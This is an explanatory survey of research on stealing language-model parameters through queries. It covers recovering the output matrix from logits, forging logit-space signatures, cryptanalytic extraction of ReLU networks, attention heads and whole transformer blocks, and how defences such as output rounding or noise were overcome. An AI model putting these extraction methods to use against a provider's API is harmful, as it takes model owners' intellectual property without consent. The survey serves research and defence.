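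Customers could use this to find out what a company has changed. If a model's answers change but its space stays the same, the company has left W alone and probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only some of the other layers. If the space also changes, the company has probably retrained the whole model. Auditors could also catch a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of that model's licence, though a company that expected the test could evade it by retraining the model slightly.

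*A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes the same idea as a way for developers to prove ownership. A developer would only need to keep a copy of W and compare it with logits from the suspect's API. Retraining the other layers while leaving W unchanged produces a different model with the same space, although the paper treats it as impossible for two different models to share one. This helps developers prove ownership, because the logits of a stolen model still match W if the thief retrains only those layers.

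This signature is easy to forge. Anyone who has worked out the space that a model's logits occupy can adjust any list of logits to fall inside it. Finlayson and colleagues did this in their work on signatures, moving the outputs of several open models into one another's spaces.

A more recent proposal uses only the order of the tokens. In the three-token model, the logits always rank the tokens 1, 2, 3 or the reverse, so only two of the six possible orders occur. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same restriction applies to real models and quickly becomes severe as they grow. With seven tokens and a width of three, one random matrix allowed 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. The test is sensitive to very small changes in the weights. After a single training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001,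 a small Pythia model could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings taken from it beforehand.

They also proved that constructing another matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard. Approximating W was easier, and complete rankings without probabilities were enough for a rough estimate. But a ranking has to be long to identify a large model. In the example they tried, they needed the order of the top 2,481 tokens to tell an 8-billion-parameter model from a version of itself with further training.

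### How small a part of the model this is

For LLaMA 65B, W has 8,192 × 32,000 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 percent of the model's parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share is nearly 2 percent. The share usually falls as models grow, because doubling the width doubles the size of W but roughly quadruples the size of every other layer, and larger models usually have more layers. A larger vocabulary raises the share. In the gpt-oss models, W has about 579 million entries, which is 2.8 percent of the smaller model and 0.5 percent of the larger one.

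Nobody has shown that this fraction would be very useful to a competitor. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, but thought it might help with other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits to customers outweighed the harm to companies, and argued that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model. The result matters more as a counterexample to the view that precise extraction from production models was impractical. Carlini and colleagues write that most researchers, including themselves, had held this view.

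Asked whether the method could be extended to the whole model, its developers answered "Probably not." The method requires every output to be a weighted sum of the same fixed columns. The step from the hidden vector to the logits meets this requirement, but the earlier layers contain nonlinear operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, any one of which breaks the method.

Khilar offers a different explanation, that the outputs don't contain the information. In a toy model with one more layer below the last, the data entering that layer varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one of the layer's matrices could be changed without affecting any output. The proportion of such weights is probably much lower in real models, given that GPT-2 Small uses at least 757 of its 768 dimensions. A copy can also get these weights wrong and still produce the same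 outputs. Khilar's argument is a good reason to think the exact weights can't be recovered, but the nonlinearity is the harder obstacle for someone who only wants a model that behaves identically.

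## Why methods that recover small networks do not carry over to language models

Researchers have recovered every layer of some small networks using only the networks' inputs and outputs, so nonlinear layers do not always protect a network. Their methods depend on ReLU (rectified linear unit), the step in the earlier two-neuron network that replaces negative numbers with zero.

### How a kink reveals a neuron

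Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by 2, subtracts 6, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 3:

f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 6)

The output is zero until x reaches 3, then rises by 6 for every unit of x, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. The position of the kink gives the ratio of the bias (the subtracted number) to the incoming weight. The change in slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. An observer can't tell whether those weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, but only because of the rescaling symmetry.

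The two-input neuron 3 × max(0, 2x + y − 6) has a kink along the line 2x + y = 6. Crossing the line changes the slope by 6 in the x direction and by 3 in the y direction, so the incoming weights must be in the ratio 2 to 1. The same comparison works for a neuron with thousands of inputs.

A network of such neurons is piecewise linear: its inputs divide into regions, and within each region every neuron stays either on or off, so the network is linear there. Researchers call an input at the edge of a region, where some neuron switches, a critical point. Someone who has worked out the first layer can compute its outputs, treat the remaining layers as a smaller network and repeat the process on them.

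A kink does not show on which side the neuron is active. The functions max(0, t) and max(0, −t) have the same kink at zero and differ only by the linear function t, which other neurons could supply. Each neuron's sign is therefore unknown, and unlike a wrong scale, a wrong sign changes the network's behaviour. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible combinations of signs.

### Recovery from exact scores

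In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated recovering a network's weights like finding a cipher's secret key. Cryptographers design ciphers to keep the key secret even from someone who can encrypt any message they like, but nobody designs neural networks to resist the equivalent attack. The largest network they recovered classified images of handwritten digits and had only one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). Their copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Because they had to search through the combinations of signs, their deeper networks had at most three hidden layers, with a few tens of neurons in each layer after the first.

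Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with a statistical test in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. A small change in a neuron's input affects the rest of the network if the neuron is on, but ReLU blocks the change if it is off. Comparing the effects on either side of a kink therefore reveals the sign. The time this takes grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the number of neurons, instead of doubling with each one. They also noted that kinks remain visible after a softmax, so the output softmax protects these networks no more than it protects a language model's logits.

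They demonstrated the test on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but they assumed that the attacker already knew everything about the weights except their signs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the existing method for recovering the weights without their signs had never worked in practice beyond the third hidden layer. In deeper layers, too few neurons may be active at once to expose all the weights, and kinks from later layers can be mistaken for kinks from the layer under study.

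Liu and colleagues corrected for both problems and recovered networks with eight hidden layers from start to finish, though each layer had only eight neurons. In one of these networks, they found 99.7 percent of the weights that could affect the output, but the few missing weights still affected the output for about a quarter of inputs. With 16 neurons per layer, the recovery failed at the seventh layer.

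### When the attacker sees only the chosen class

All these methods need the network's exact numerical output. Many classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "car", and earlier researchers considered this a defence. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that labels alone can be enough, at least for networks that choose between two classes, but their method's running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

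Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a faster method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). They pointed out that Chen and colleagues' networks had at most four neurons in their hidden layers, so nearly all the parameters must have been weights on the inputs. Their own method uses the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes from "dog" to "car". This surface is flat within each patch and bends where it crosses into the next, so the method can locate the kinks from the bends, without any scores.

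They reported extracting nearly a million parameters from a trained image classifier. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that they used information from inside the network to work out the signs. A later version of the original work includes a test without inside access, on an artificial network whose specially arranged weights make the signs much easier to find. Experiments on larger networks still commonly used inside access in 2026. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes its experiments on a network with 3,072 inputs as only partly black-box.

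The claim of polynomial time also has a weakness, because it assumes that every neuron switches on and off often enough for an attacker to find its kink. If the earlier layers only ever send the neuron in the example values above 5, its output is always 6x − 18, a straight line with no kink. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, looked for such neurons in trained networks with 20 layers. They found that the neurons least likely to switch in each layer did so with a probability that fell exponentially with depth. Finding their kinks could therefore take exponentially many queries, so the method is not always polynomial.

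A copy can leave out a neuron that is always off, but not one that is always on, because its output affects every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one always-on neuron, they got errors in the next layer that more data could not remove. They proposed recovering the neuron's combined effect from the next layer, which gives a correct copy as long as the neuron stays on. This problem probably matters mainly in deep networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-on neurons in their trained network of eight hidden layers, and Ito and colleagues found none in the shallower networks they studied in 2026.

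Those shallower networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and Ito and colleagues recovered them from labels alone. This was the first complete recovery of trained deep ReLU networks in this setting without inside access. They found every neuron except those that were almost never active, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of random-noise test inputs. These figures do not directly measure how well the copies would agree with the originals on real images.

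| Work | Hidden layers | Parameters | Visible output | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | 1 layer of 128 neurons | 100,480 | exact score | 3 million queries, under an hour |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023), signs only | 8 layers of 256 | 1.2 million | exact scores | 32 minutes on 256 cores |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | at most 4 neurons in all | up to about 100,000 | class only | several hours on one core |
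| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), with inside access | 3 layers of 256, 1 of 64 | 935,370 | class only | polynomial time, on a multi-core server |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 8 layers of 8 | about 6,800 | exact score | 300 million queries, under two hours |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 6 layers of 16 | about 14,100 | class only | 106 billion queries |

The largest networks in the table are the ones for which the researchers assumed part of the answer or examined the network's internals. Complete recovery took about 30 queries per parameter for the single-layer network of 2020 and about 7.5 million per parameter for the six-layer network of 2026, partly because the attackers of the six-layer network saw only labels.

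### Five obstacles in language models

Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrices of ada and babbage, and in the same paper they gave five reasons why the ReLU methods do not work on production language models.

The ReLU methods depend on changing an input by tiny amounts and measuring how the output changes. This is possible with a classifier that accepts any numbers as pixel values, but not with a language model, which takes tokens as input. Each token becomes one of V fixed vectors, so a prompt can't change by a tiny amount. If the one-input neuron in the example accepted only the inputs 1, 4 and 9, an observer would see outputs of 0, 6 and 36. That would be enough to work out one neuron, but with thousands of neurons, many arrangements of kinks would produce the same outputs at the available inputs.

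Recovering a network can be much harder when the attacker cannot choose the inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Blum and Rivest that, for a fixed list of inputs and outputs, deciding whether some network of only three neurons fits the list is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Attackers who can query any point avoid this difficulty. An API customer is between these two cases because they can choose any prompt but cannot query the points between prompts.

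Many language models also use smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, instead of ReLU. These round off ReLU's corner, so the slope changes gradually and there is no kink to find. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov called ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their work. Smoothness does not necessarily remove the information about the weights, though. Fefferman proved in 1994 that the complete outputs of a network with another smooth activation, the sigmoid, determine its weights up to symmetry, but the proof gave no practical way to find them.

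More recent work has weakened this obstacle. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) lists research on several other activations, with different methods for each. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) uses the curvature itself. Each neuron bends the output only along the direction of its own incoming weights, so curvature measurements contain a mixture of those directions.

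Hasan and Vassilev tested this on transformers that classify images. They sent 8,193 queries to one feed-forward block, the small neural network inside a transformer layer, and recovered its weight directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. A similarity of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, far less exact than the ReLU recoveries. After they fitted the block's remaining parameters, the classifier with the substitute block still chose the same label as the original more than 92 percent of the time. They had to feed vectors of their choice into the block and read its numerical output directly, which a language model's API does not allow.

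Transformers also differ from the networks that the ReLU methods were designed for, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies ReLU, and information has no other route. In a transformer, attention multiplies vectors by weights calculated from those same vectors, so its output is nonlinear even where no neuron switches on or off. Normalisation is also nonlinear, because it divides a vector by a measure of its length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) when divided by their lengths, so doubling the input does not change the output. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which gives information a way around the layer. By 2026, researchers had made some progress on attention in isolation.

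Size is an obstacle too. The smallest LLaMA model has nearly 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table, and about 500,000 times as many as the one that Ito and colleagues recovered from labels. Larger models take more queries to recover, and small errors build up with depth because each recovered layer is the starting point for the next. But these particular methods would fail even on a language model with only 100,000 parameters, because it would still take tokens and use attention.

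The remaining obstacle is precision. Measuring a slope means dividing a small change in the output by a small change in the input. If an input moves by 0.0001 where the slope is 6, the output changes by 0.0006. An API that rounds to three decimal places would report a change of either 0 or 0.001, which implies a slope of 0 or 10. A larger step would reduce the effect of rounding, but in a big network it would cross many kinks at once. The published methods assume 64-bit arithmetic, which has about 16 significant digits, but language models usually compute with far fewer.

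The label-only results show that coarse outputs don't always prevent recovery. An attacker who sees only "dog" or "car" can still locate the point where the label changes very precisely by adjusting the input in ever smaller steps. Prompts are made of tokens and don't allow such steps, so low precision is a more serious obstacle for language models than for image classifiers. Even with continuous inputs, numerical errors accumulate in deeper layers, which is why Ito and colleagues described both their 2025 method and the one it improved on as entirely theoretical.

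### Why recovering W does not open the next layer

The ReLU methods start at the input, where the attacker knows exactly what enters the first layer. The method that recovered W starts at the output, where the attacker lacks that advantage. For each prompt, the attacker can calculate G⁻¹g(x), which is the hidden vector g(x) from the model's final normalisation multiplied by an unknown matrix. To recover the layer before it as the ReLU methods do, the attacker would also need to know that layer's input. But that input is another hidden vector, which the earlier layers have computed from the prompt. The attacker can neither see it nor set it to a chosen value, and changing one word of the prompt moves it in an unknown direction.

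An attacker can recover W without seeing the vectors that enter it, because the softmax bottleneck confines the logits to a low-dimensional subspace. A transformer layer turns d numbers into d numbers, so its outputs can fill all d dimensions. Without a constraint like the one on the logits, many combinations of layer and input explain the same output. A value of 9 could come from a layer that triples 3 or from one that adds 1 to 8. Outputs for many prompts might still rule out the wrong combinations, but the attacker would have to solve for many layers together, back to the tokens.

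The unknown mixture makes even the final normalisation hard to undo. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. If the mixture doubles the first entry, the attacker sees (6, 4) and (10, 0), with lengths of about 7.2 and 10, and cannot tell that the originals were equally long. The outputs determine the part of G that contains such distortions, but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to extract it.

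"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes earlier high-fidelity methods as "all-or-nothing". Those methods recovered whole networks, but only small ones with ReLU activations. The paper's own method recovered one layer of a much larger model, and the paper describes "no obvious methodology" for going further.

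## Recovering the parameters of softmax attention and single transformer blocks

In 2026, several research groups recovered the parameters of attention, which the ReLU methods cannot handle. By December, one group had recovered a complete transformer block with about a million parameters. All the groups worked on isolated parts or small synthetic models. They fed in vectors they chose and read the resulting numbers directly, which no text API allows.

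### Why attention has no kinks

An attention layer usually has several heads, each of which computes its own weighted average of the vectors with its own parameters. The simplest version that researchers have studied has one head and returns a single number for the last position:

f(X) = α₁(x₁ · v) + … + α_N(x_N · v), with αᵢ = exp(xᵢ · Aq) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · Aq)

where

- X is the input, a sequence of N vectors x₁ to x_N, each of length d;
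- q is the last of these vectors, x_N;
- A is a d × d matrix that sets the scores, so that position i has the score xᵢ · Aq;
- v is a vector of length d that gives position i the value xᵢ · v;
- αᵢ is the attention weight that softmax gives to position i.

Suppose two positions have values of 10 and 20. If their scores are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the output is 15. If the second score is higher by 1, the second position's weight is 0.731 and the output is 17.31. If it is higher by 5, the output is 19.93. The output rises smoothly from 10 towards 20, and nothing switches on or off. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, give this as the reason the ReLU methods do not work on attention.

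But the curve has a known formula that can be reversed. Someone who knows that the values are 10 and 20 and sees an output of 17.31 can work out that the second weight is 0.731. The logarithm of 0.731/0.269 is 1, which is the gap between the scores. The same logarithm undoes the softmax at a language model's output. Each score is a sum of the entries of the secret matrix A multiplied by known numbers, so the gap is too. Each output therefore gives one linear equation in the entries of A, and enough such equations determine the whole matrix.

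### One attention head

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that d² + d queries are enough to find every entry of A and v, if the attacker can submit any vectors and sees the exact output. That is one query for each unknown number, or 72 queries when d is 8. The only exception is a head whose v is zero, where A can't be recovered because the output is always zero.

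They were surprised that this was so easy. Researchers have had much more trouble proving that queries can recover a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which looks like a similar problem. Attention is also hard to learn from random examples. As with the ReLU networks, recovery is easier here mainly because the attacker can choose the inputs.

Most real heads have fewer than d² unknowns. A is the product of two thinner matrices, which limits its rank to a number r much smaller than d. With d = 256 and r = 32, for example, A has 65,536 entries, but about 15,000 numbers determine all of them. For such heads, Bhattamishra and colleagues gave a method whose number of queries grows in proportion to rd instead of d².

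Small errors in the outputs can cause large errors in the recovered gap when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. If the output of 19.93 in the example were rounded to 20, the second weight would appear to be 1 and the logarithm would give an infinite gap. An output of 17.31 rounded to 17.3 still gives a gap of almost exactly 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that recovery remains possible with small output errors, as long as the head's parameters allow inputs that keep the weights away from 0 and 1. With somewhat stronger assumptions, they extended this result to an attacker who sees only a yes-or-no answer.

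### Several heads at once

A layer with several heads adds their outputs together, and the observer sees only the sum. This creates an ambiguity that a single head doesn't have. Suppose two heads have the same A, so they always give a position the same weight. If their values for that position are 3 and 5, the sum is the same as it would be with values of 2 and 6. Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that queries can't identify the parameters of multi-head attention without further assumptions.

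This ambiguity, like the ambiguity in the order of a layer's neurons, does not protect anything an attacker needs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, defined a canonical form that removes it. They merge heads that have the same A by adding their v vectors, and drop the merged head if the sum is zero. Two models have the same canonical form exactly when they give the same output for every sequence of three vectors, so recovering this form means recovering everything the layer does.

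Kim and Kim tell the heads apart by how attention spreads over repeated vectors. When a head attends to one vector and m identical copies of another, it gives the first a weight of r/(m + r), where r now stands for the exponential of the first vector's score minus the second's. As m goes from 1 to 3, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.25 in a head with r = 1, but only from 0.91 to 0.77 in a head with r = 10. The observer sees the sum of several such curves. Because every curve has this form, only one set of heads can produce a given sum.

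For H heads, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. With six heads and d = 8, it would take 1,525 queries to determine 432 numbers. But the proof assumes exact outputs and exact arithmetic, and curves with similar values of r are hard to separate when the data contain errors. Kim and Kim used 180 digits in their calculations and showed that there is no general limit on how much an error in the outputs can grow, even if no two heads are identical.

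Wang and colleagues studied the same problem, also in August 2026, and tested their method with finite precision. They recovered an attention layer with a token dimension of 8 and six heads to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. This is almost as exact as 64-bit floating-point numbers allow, since those near 1 are spaced 2⁻⁵² apart. However, the layer was tiny, and the target's output had full 64-bit precision.

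Wang and colleagues also found a way to recover one-layer transformers whose feed-forward networks have biases. To reach the attention layer behind a feed-forward network, both earlier proofs compared the outputs for an input and its negative. This cancels the ReLU nonlinearity because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for every z, but the cancellation fails when there is a bias. With a bias of 1 and z = 2, for example, the difference is max(0, 3) − max(0, −1), which is 3 instead of 2.

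### Smooth and gated feed-forward layers

The same property holds for some smooth activation functions, including SiLU and GELU. SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), gives about 1.76 for z = 2 and −0.24 for z = −2, and the difference is again exactly 2. These functions have no kink, but an attacker can use their exact formulas instead.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended the recovery of ordinary networks to a broad class of activation functions. They concluded that neither a smooth activation nor a secret one is an effective defence. Their work covers layers that apply the activation to each number separately. Many recent language models instead use gated layers, which compute two sets of numbers from the same input, apply the activation to one set and multiply the two sets together. Alibaba's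 Qwen3 models use the SiLU version, called SwiGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* covers this design, combining measurements of curvature with comparisons between opposite inputs.

Hasan and Vassilev's partial recovery of smooth layers in small image transformers, described earlier, involved input vectors with only 64 entries. The number of queries needed for one set of curvature measurements grows with the square of that length. They also tested two possible defences, rounding the layer's outputs and adding random noise to them. Both made recovery much worse. But after Hasan and Vassilev changed the size of the steps between their measurements, the average similarity between recovered and true directions returned to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise, close to the original results. Such defences may therefore fail against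 an attacker who adjusts the attack.

### A complete transformer block

A transformer block in a language model combines attention with a feed-forward network. The block normalises its input, applies attention and adds the result to the original input. It then normalises that sum, applies the feed-forward network and adds the result to that same sum before normalisation. Recovering the parameters from the final sum alone is a circular problem, because the feed-forward network's input depends on the unknown attention parameters, and the effect of attention is visible only through the unknown feed-forward network.

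Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) got around this problem in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, dated 3 December, by using sequences that contain only one vector. Softmax gives that vector a weight of 1 whatever its score, so all the heads together act as a single fixed matrix. They could therefore estimate the combined effect of the heads before they knew any head individually, and work out what entered the feed-forward network. They recovered that network, used it to work back to the separate heads, and finally adjusted all the parameters together to match the block's outputs.

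The attacker in these experiments knows the block's design and dimensions but none of its weights. It can submit any sequence of vectors up to a maximum length and size, and sees only the complete block's output vector for the last position. This access is more restricted than in most earlier work on feed-forward layers, where the attacker could query the layer in isolation.

Zheng and colleagues tested blocks of five sizes with random weights, from about 2,000 parameters to about a million. The feed-forward networks used either ReLU with biases or SwiGLU without them. All 72 runs succeeded. The largest blocks had a width of 256 and eight heads:

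| Feed-forward network | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 788,224 | 368,432 | 0.47 |
| SwiGLU | 1,049,088 | 268,088 to 333,624 | 0.26 to 0.32 |

Fewer than one query per parameter was enough because each query returned a vector of 256 numbers. For the SwiGLU block, the attacker received at least 65 numbers for every parameter. An attacker who saw one number per query, as in the work on attention alone, would need far more queries. The smallest blocks, which returned only 16 numbers per query, took between five and seven queries per parameter.

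The group also ran the target blocks in four number formats, including the two 16-bit formats that language models often use. They then compared the copies with the originals on new random sequences:

| Format | Largest rounding error for one number | Largest difference between copy and original |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 0.05% | 0.11% |
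| BF16 | 0.4% | 0.82% |

The middle column follows from the formats and shows the largest relative error that storing a single number can introduce. In the 16-bit formats, the copies' outputs differed from the originals' by only about twice this amount. The originals also round their results at many intermediate steps, so much of the remaining difference probably comes from that rounding, which a copy could reproduce only by imitating the same arithmetic.

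The recovered weights were less accurate than the outputs. In BF16, the worst neuron's weights were off by about 3 percent in the largest ReLU block and 9 percent in the smallest. This would matter to someone who wanted the exact weights, but much less to someone who wanted a block that behaves the same way.

The method works at low precision because it avoids the tiny steps that the ReLU methods depend on. Zheng and colleagues fitted the feed-forward network to its outputs at widely spaced inputs, where the differences between outputs are much larger than the rounding error. This is more like ordinary training than a search for kinks, although it still uses the known structure of the block.

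Random weights may have made the task easier. In a block of width 256, normalisation keeps every vector entering the feed-forward network within 16 units of the origin. With the weights and biases that Zheng and colleagues drew, the boundary where a ReLU neuron switches usually lies within a few tenths of a unit of the origin, so practically every neuron switches for some inputs. Ito and colleagues found neurons in trained networks that almost never switched, and the new method cannot separately identify a neuron that stays on or off for every permitted input. Trained attention heads might also be more alike than random ones. Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet tested larger blocks from trained language models.

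### Small models with several layers

A language model passes its vectors through dozens of blocks, so even a perfect copy of one block is only a small part of the model. Recovering several blocks together is harder because the attacker no longer sees what passes between them. In November 2026, Lin, Ma and colleagues presented a method for this in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*, which Zheng and colleagues describe as concurrent work. The method uses changes in the scale of the inputs to separate the effects of different layers.

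Lin and colleagues' models have normalisation, residual connections and SwiGLU networks, like many current language models. They also have rotary positional encodings, a common way of making attention depend on token order. Zheng and colleagues left out positional encodings, so their block ignores the order of the vectors before the last one.

The attacker in this work also has more generous access in two other ways. It sees the final internal vector at every position, not just the last, and the experiments computed the target's outputs in a 128-bit format with about 34 significant digits, compared with two or three for BF16. The models were small and synthetic, and it is unclear whether the method would still work with the rounding on ordinary hardware.

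### What is left of the five obstacles

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed obstacles to recovering a language model with the methods used on ReLU networks: token inputs, other activation functions, the transformer's architecture, model size and low precision. Work from 2026 has considerably weakened three of them.

The protection provided by the architecture has weakened most. In 2024 there was no known way to recover attention. Two years later, attention, normalisation and residual connections no longer prevent the recovery of a single block if the attacker can query it directly. Recovery has not yet been demonstrated at the scale of Zheng and colleagues' experiments for some common features, such as grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights to save memory.

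Smooth activation functions are also much less of an obstacle than they used to be. The largest SwiGLU block took fewer queries to recover than the largest ReLU block, although SwiGLU might have been expected to be harder.

Low precision limited the accuracy of the copy but did not prevent recovery when the attacker received a whole vector of rounded numbers for each query. Zheng and colleagues point out that more precise calculations afterwards cannot restore the information lost to rounding.

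Token inputs are as much of an obstacle as before. Every method in this section needs inputs that can take any real values, and several rely on exact relationships between inputs, such as one vector being the negative of another. A language model's token vectors are fixed and secret, and generally none is the negative of another.

Size is also still an obstacle, since the smallest LLaMA model has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest block that Zheng and colleagues recovered. Depth is probably the harder part, because errors in one block would affect the recovery of the next, and the only work on several blocks used very precise arithmetic. However, progress has been fast. Zheng and colleagues disclose that language models helped them with derivations, proofs and code, so such research may speed up further.

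### How the experiments differ from an API

An API differs from these experiments in what it reveals as well as in what it accepts:

| | Zheng and colleagues' experiments | Text API |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the design | complete, including all dimensions | often little or none |
| Input | any real-valued vectors within set limits | tokens |
| Output | all d numbers in one position's vector | text, sometimes with up to 20 logprobs per token |
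| Layers between input and output | one block | usually dozens, plus the output layer |

Access to a block's output may matter as much as access to its input. In the experiments, the attacker sees the block's output directly. In a language model, the first block's output passes through every later block before it affects a logit, and most APIs then hide nearly all the logits. An attacker would have to infer the block's output from its effects on a few probabilities, through layers that are also unknown.

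Keeping the design secret is a weaker protection. Most transformers have similar blocks, so an outsider could make good guesses about the type of normalisation or activation. The exact dimensions matter more, because the attack needs the number of heads and the width of the feed-forward network. Zheng and colleagues did not test what happens when the attacker gets these wrong.

Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini and colleagues recovered the output layer in "a more challenging and realistic setting", though they describe that recovery as less complete than their own result.

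Hasan and Vassilev suggest that outsiders might still get direct access to part of a model through split inference, in which different machines run different parts of one model. For example, a customer's laptop might run the first few layers and send the resulting vectors to the company's server. The customer could then replace those vectors with any others. If the server returned the vectors from its own layers instead of text, the customer would have much the same access as the attackers in these experiments. The companies that sell access to the strongest models through text APIs do not offer this, but a company that did would lose the protection that comes from accepting only tokens and hiding its layers' outputs.

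## How the cost of recovery grows with model size

Larger language models usually have wider vectors, more layers and more parameters, and each affects the cost of recovery differently. The second premise, that size makes recovery too costly, treats them as one obstacle. Researchers have the best measurements for width, because the cost of finding one property of the output matrix W grows very quickly with the hidden dimension d.

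### The ellipse in the logits

Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrix WG, where G is an unknown matrix that mixes the columns of W. Part of G can in principle be recovered, because the model normalises every hidden vector to the same length just before multiplying it by W.

In the earlier example, a mixture that doubles the first entry turned (3, 4) and (5, 0), which lie on a circle of radius 5, into (6, 4) and (10, 0). Both of the new points lie on the ellipse

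x²/100 + y²/25 = 1

since 36/100 + 16/25 = 1 and 100/100 + 0 = 1. Every other vector of length 5 also lands on this ellipse after the doubling. Someone who had worked out the ellipse from enough points would see that it is twice as wide as it is high, and could squeeze it back into a circle. But a circle looks the same however one turns it, so they could not tell whether the model had rotated the vectors before stretching them.

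The same happens in d dimensions. Normalisation puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, and W stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues call an ellipse. Like the softmax bottleneck, the ellipse is still present after the softmax. Fitting it would reveal everything about G except the undetectable rotation, so the number of unknowns in LLaMA 65B's last layer would fall from 67 million to about 34 million.

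Real outputs lie very slightly inside the ellipse, because the software adds a small constant during normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. Finlayson and colleagues found that this effect is smaller in larger models, which makes them easier targets in this one respect. On a scale where the length would be 1 without the constant, the hidden vectors of a one-million-parameter model had lengths down to about 0.988, while those of Llama 3 8B stayed within about 0.000015 of 1.

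### What the ellipse costs to find

Any ellipse in two dimensions that doesn't pass through the origin has an equation of the form

Ax² + Bxy + Cy² + Dx + Ey = 1

with five unknown numbers, so five points are generally enough to determine it. In d dimensions there are d(d + 3)/2 unknowns. Each complete output of the model supplies one point, so a model with a width of 4,096 requires 8,394,752 outputs. Finding the width itself takes only slightly more than 4,096.

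In the general case, a better algorithm would not reduce the number of outputs needed. Finlayson and colleagues point out that with too few points, many different ellipses pass through all of them, and any new point will lie off at least one of these ellipses. In a related result, De la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting* that up to about d²/4 random points in d dimensions almost always fit some ellipsoid centred on the origin, while larger numbers almost never do. At a width of 4,096, 4 million random points would probably fit one. Model outputs are not random in this way, and the ellipses of trained models might have regularities that make them easier to determine, but nobody has shown this.

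The number of API requests grows faster than the number of outputs. Each point requires d logprobs, so if an API returns only a few logprobs at a time, the number of requests per point is proportional to d. With about d²/2 points, the total grows as d³. Finlayson and colleagues add a factor of log d because prompts must get slightly longer for that many of them to be distinct.

The attacker must then solve roughly d²/2 equations with as many unknowns. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, which comes to d⁶. Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 has these effects:

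| Quantity | Growth | Effect of doubling d |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outputs to find the width | d | 2 times as many |
| Complete outputs to find the ellipse | d² | 4 times as many, or 33.6 million |
| API requests to find the ellipse | d³ log d | 8.7 times as many |
| Time to fit the ellipse | d⁶ | 64 times as long |

The third factor is 8 × 13/12, because the base-2 logarithm of d rises from 12 to 13.

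Finlayson and colleagues also estimated what the outputs would cost at OpenAI's prices in September 2025, through an API that lets customers obtain the logprob of any token they choose:

| Model | Width | Complete outputs | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| A model the size of Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

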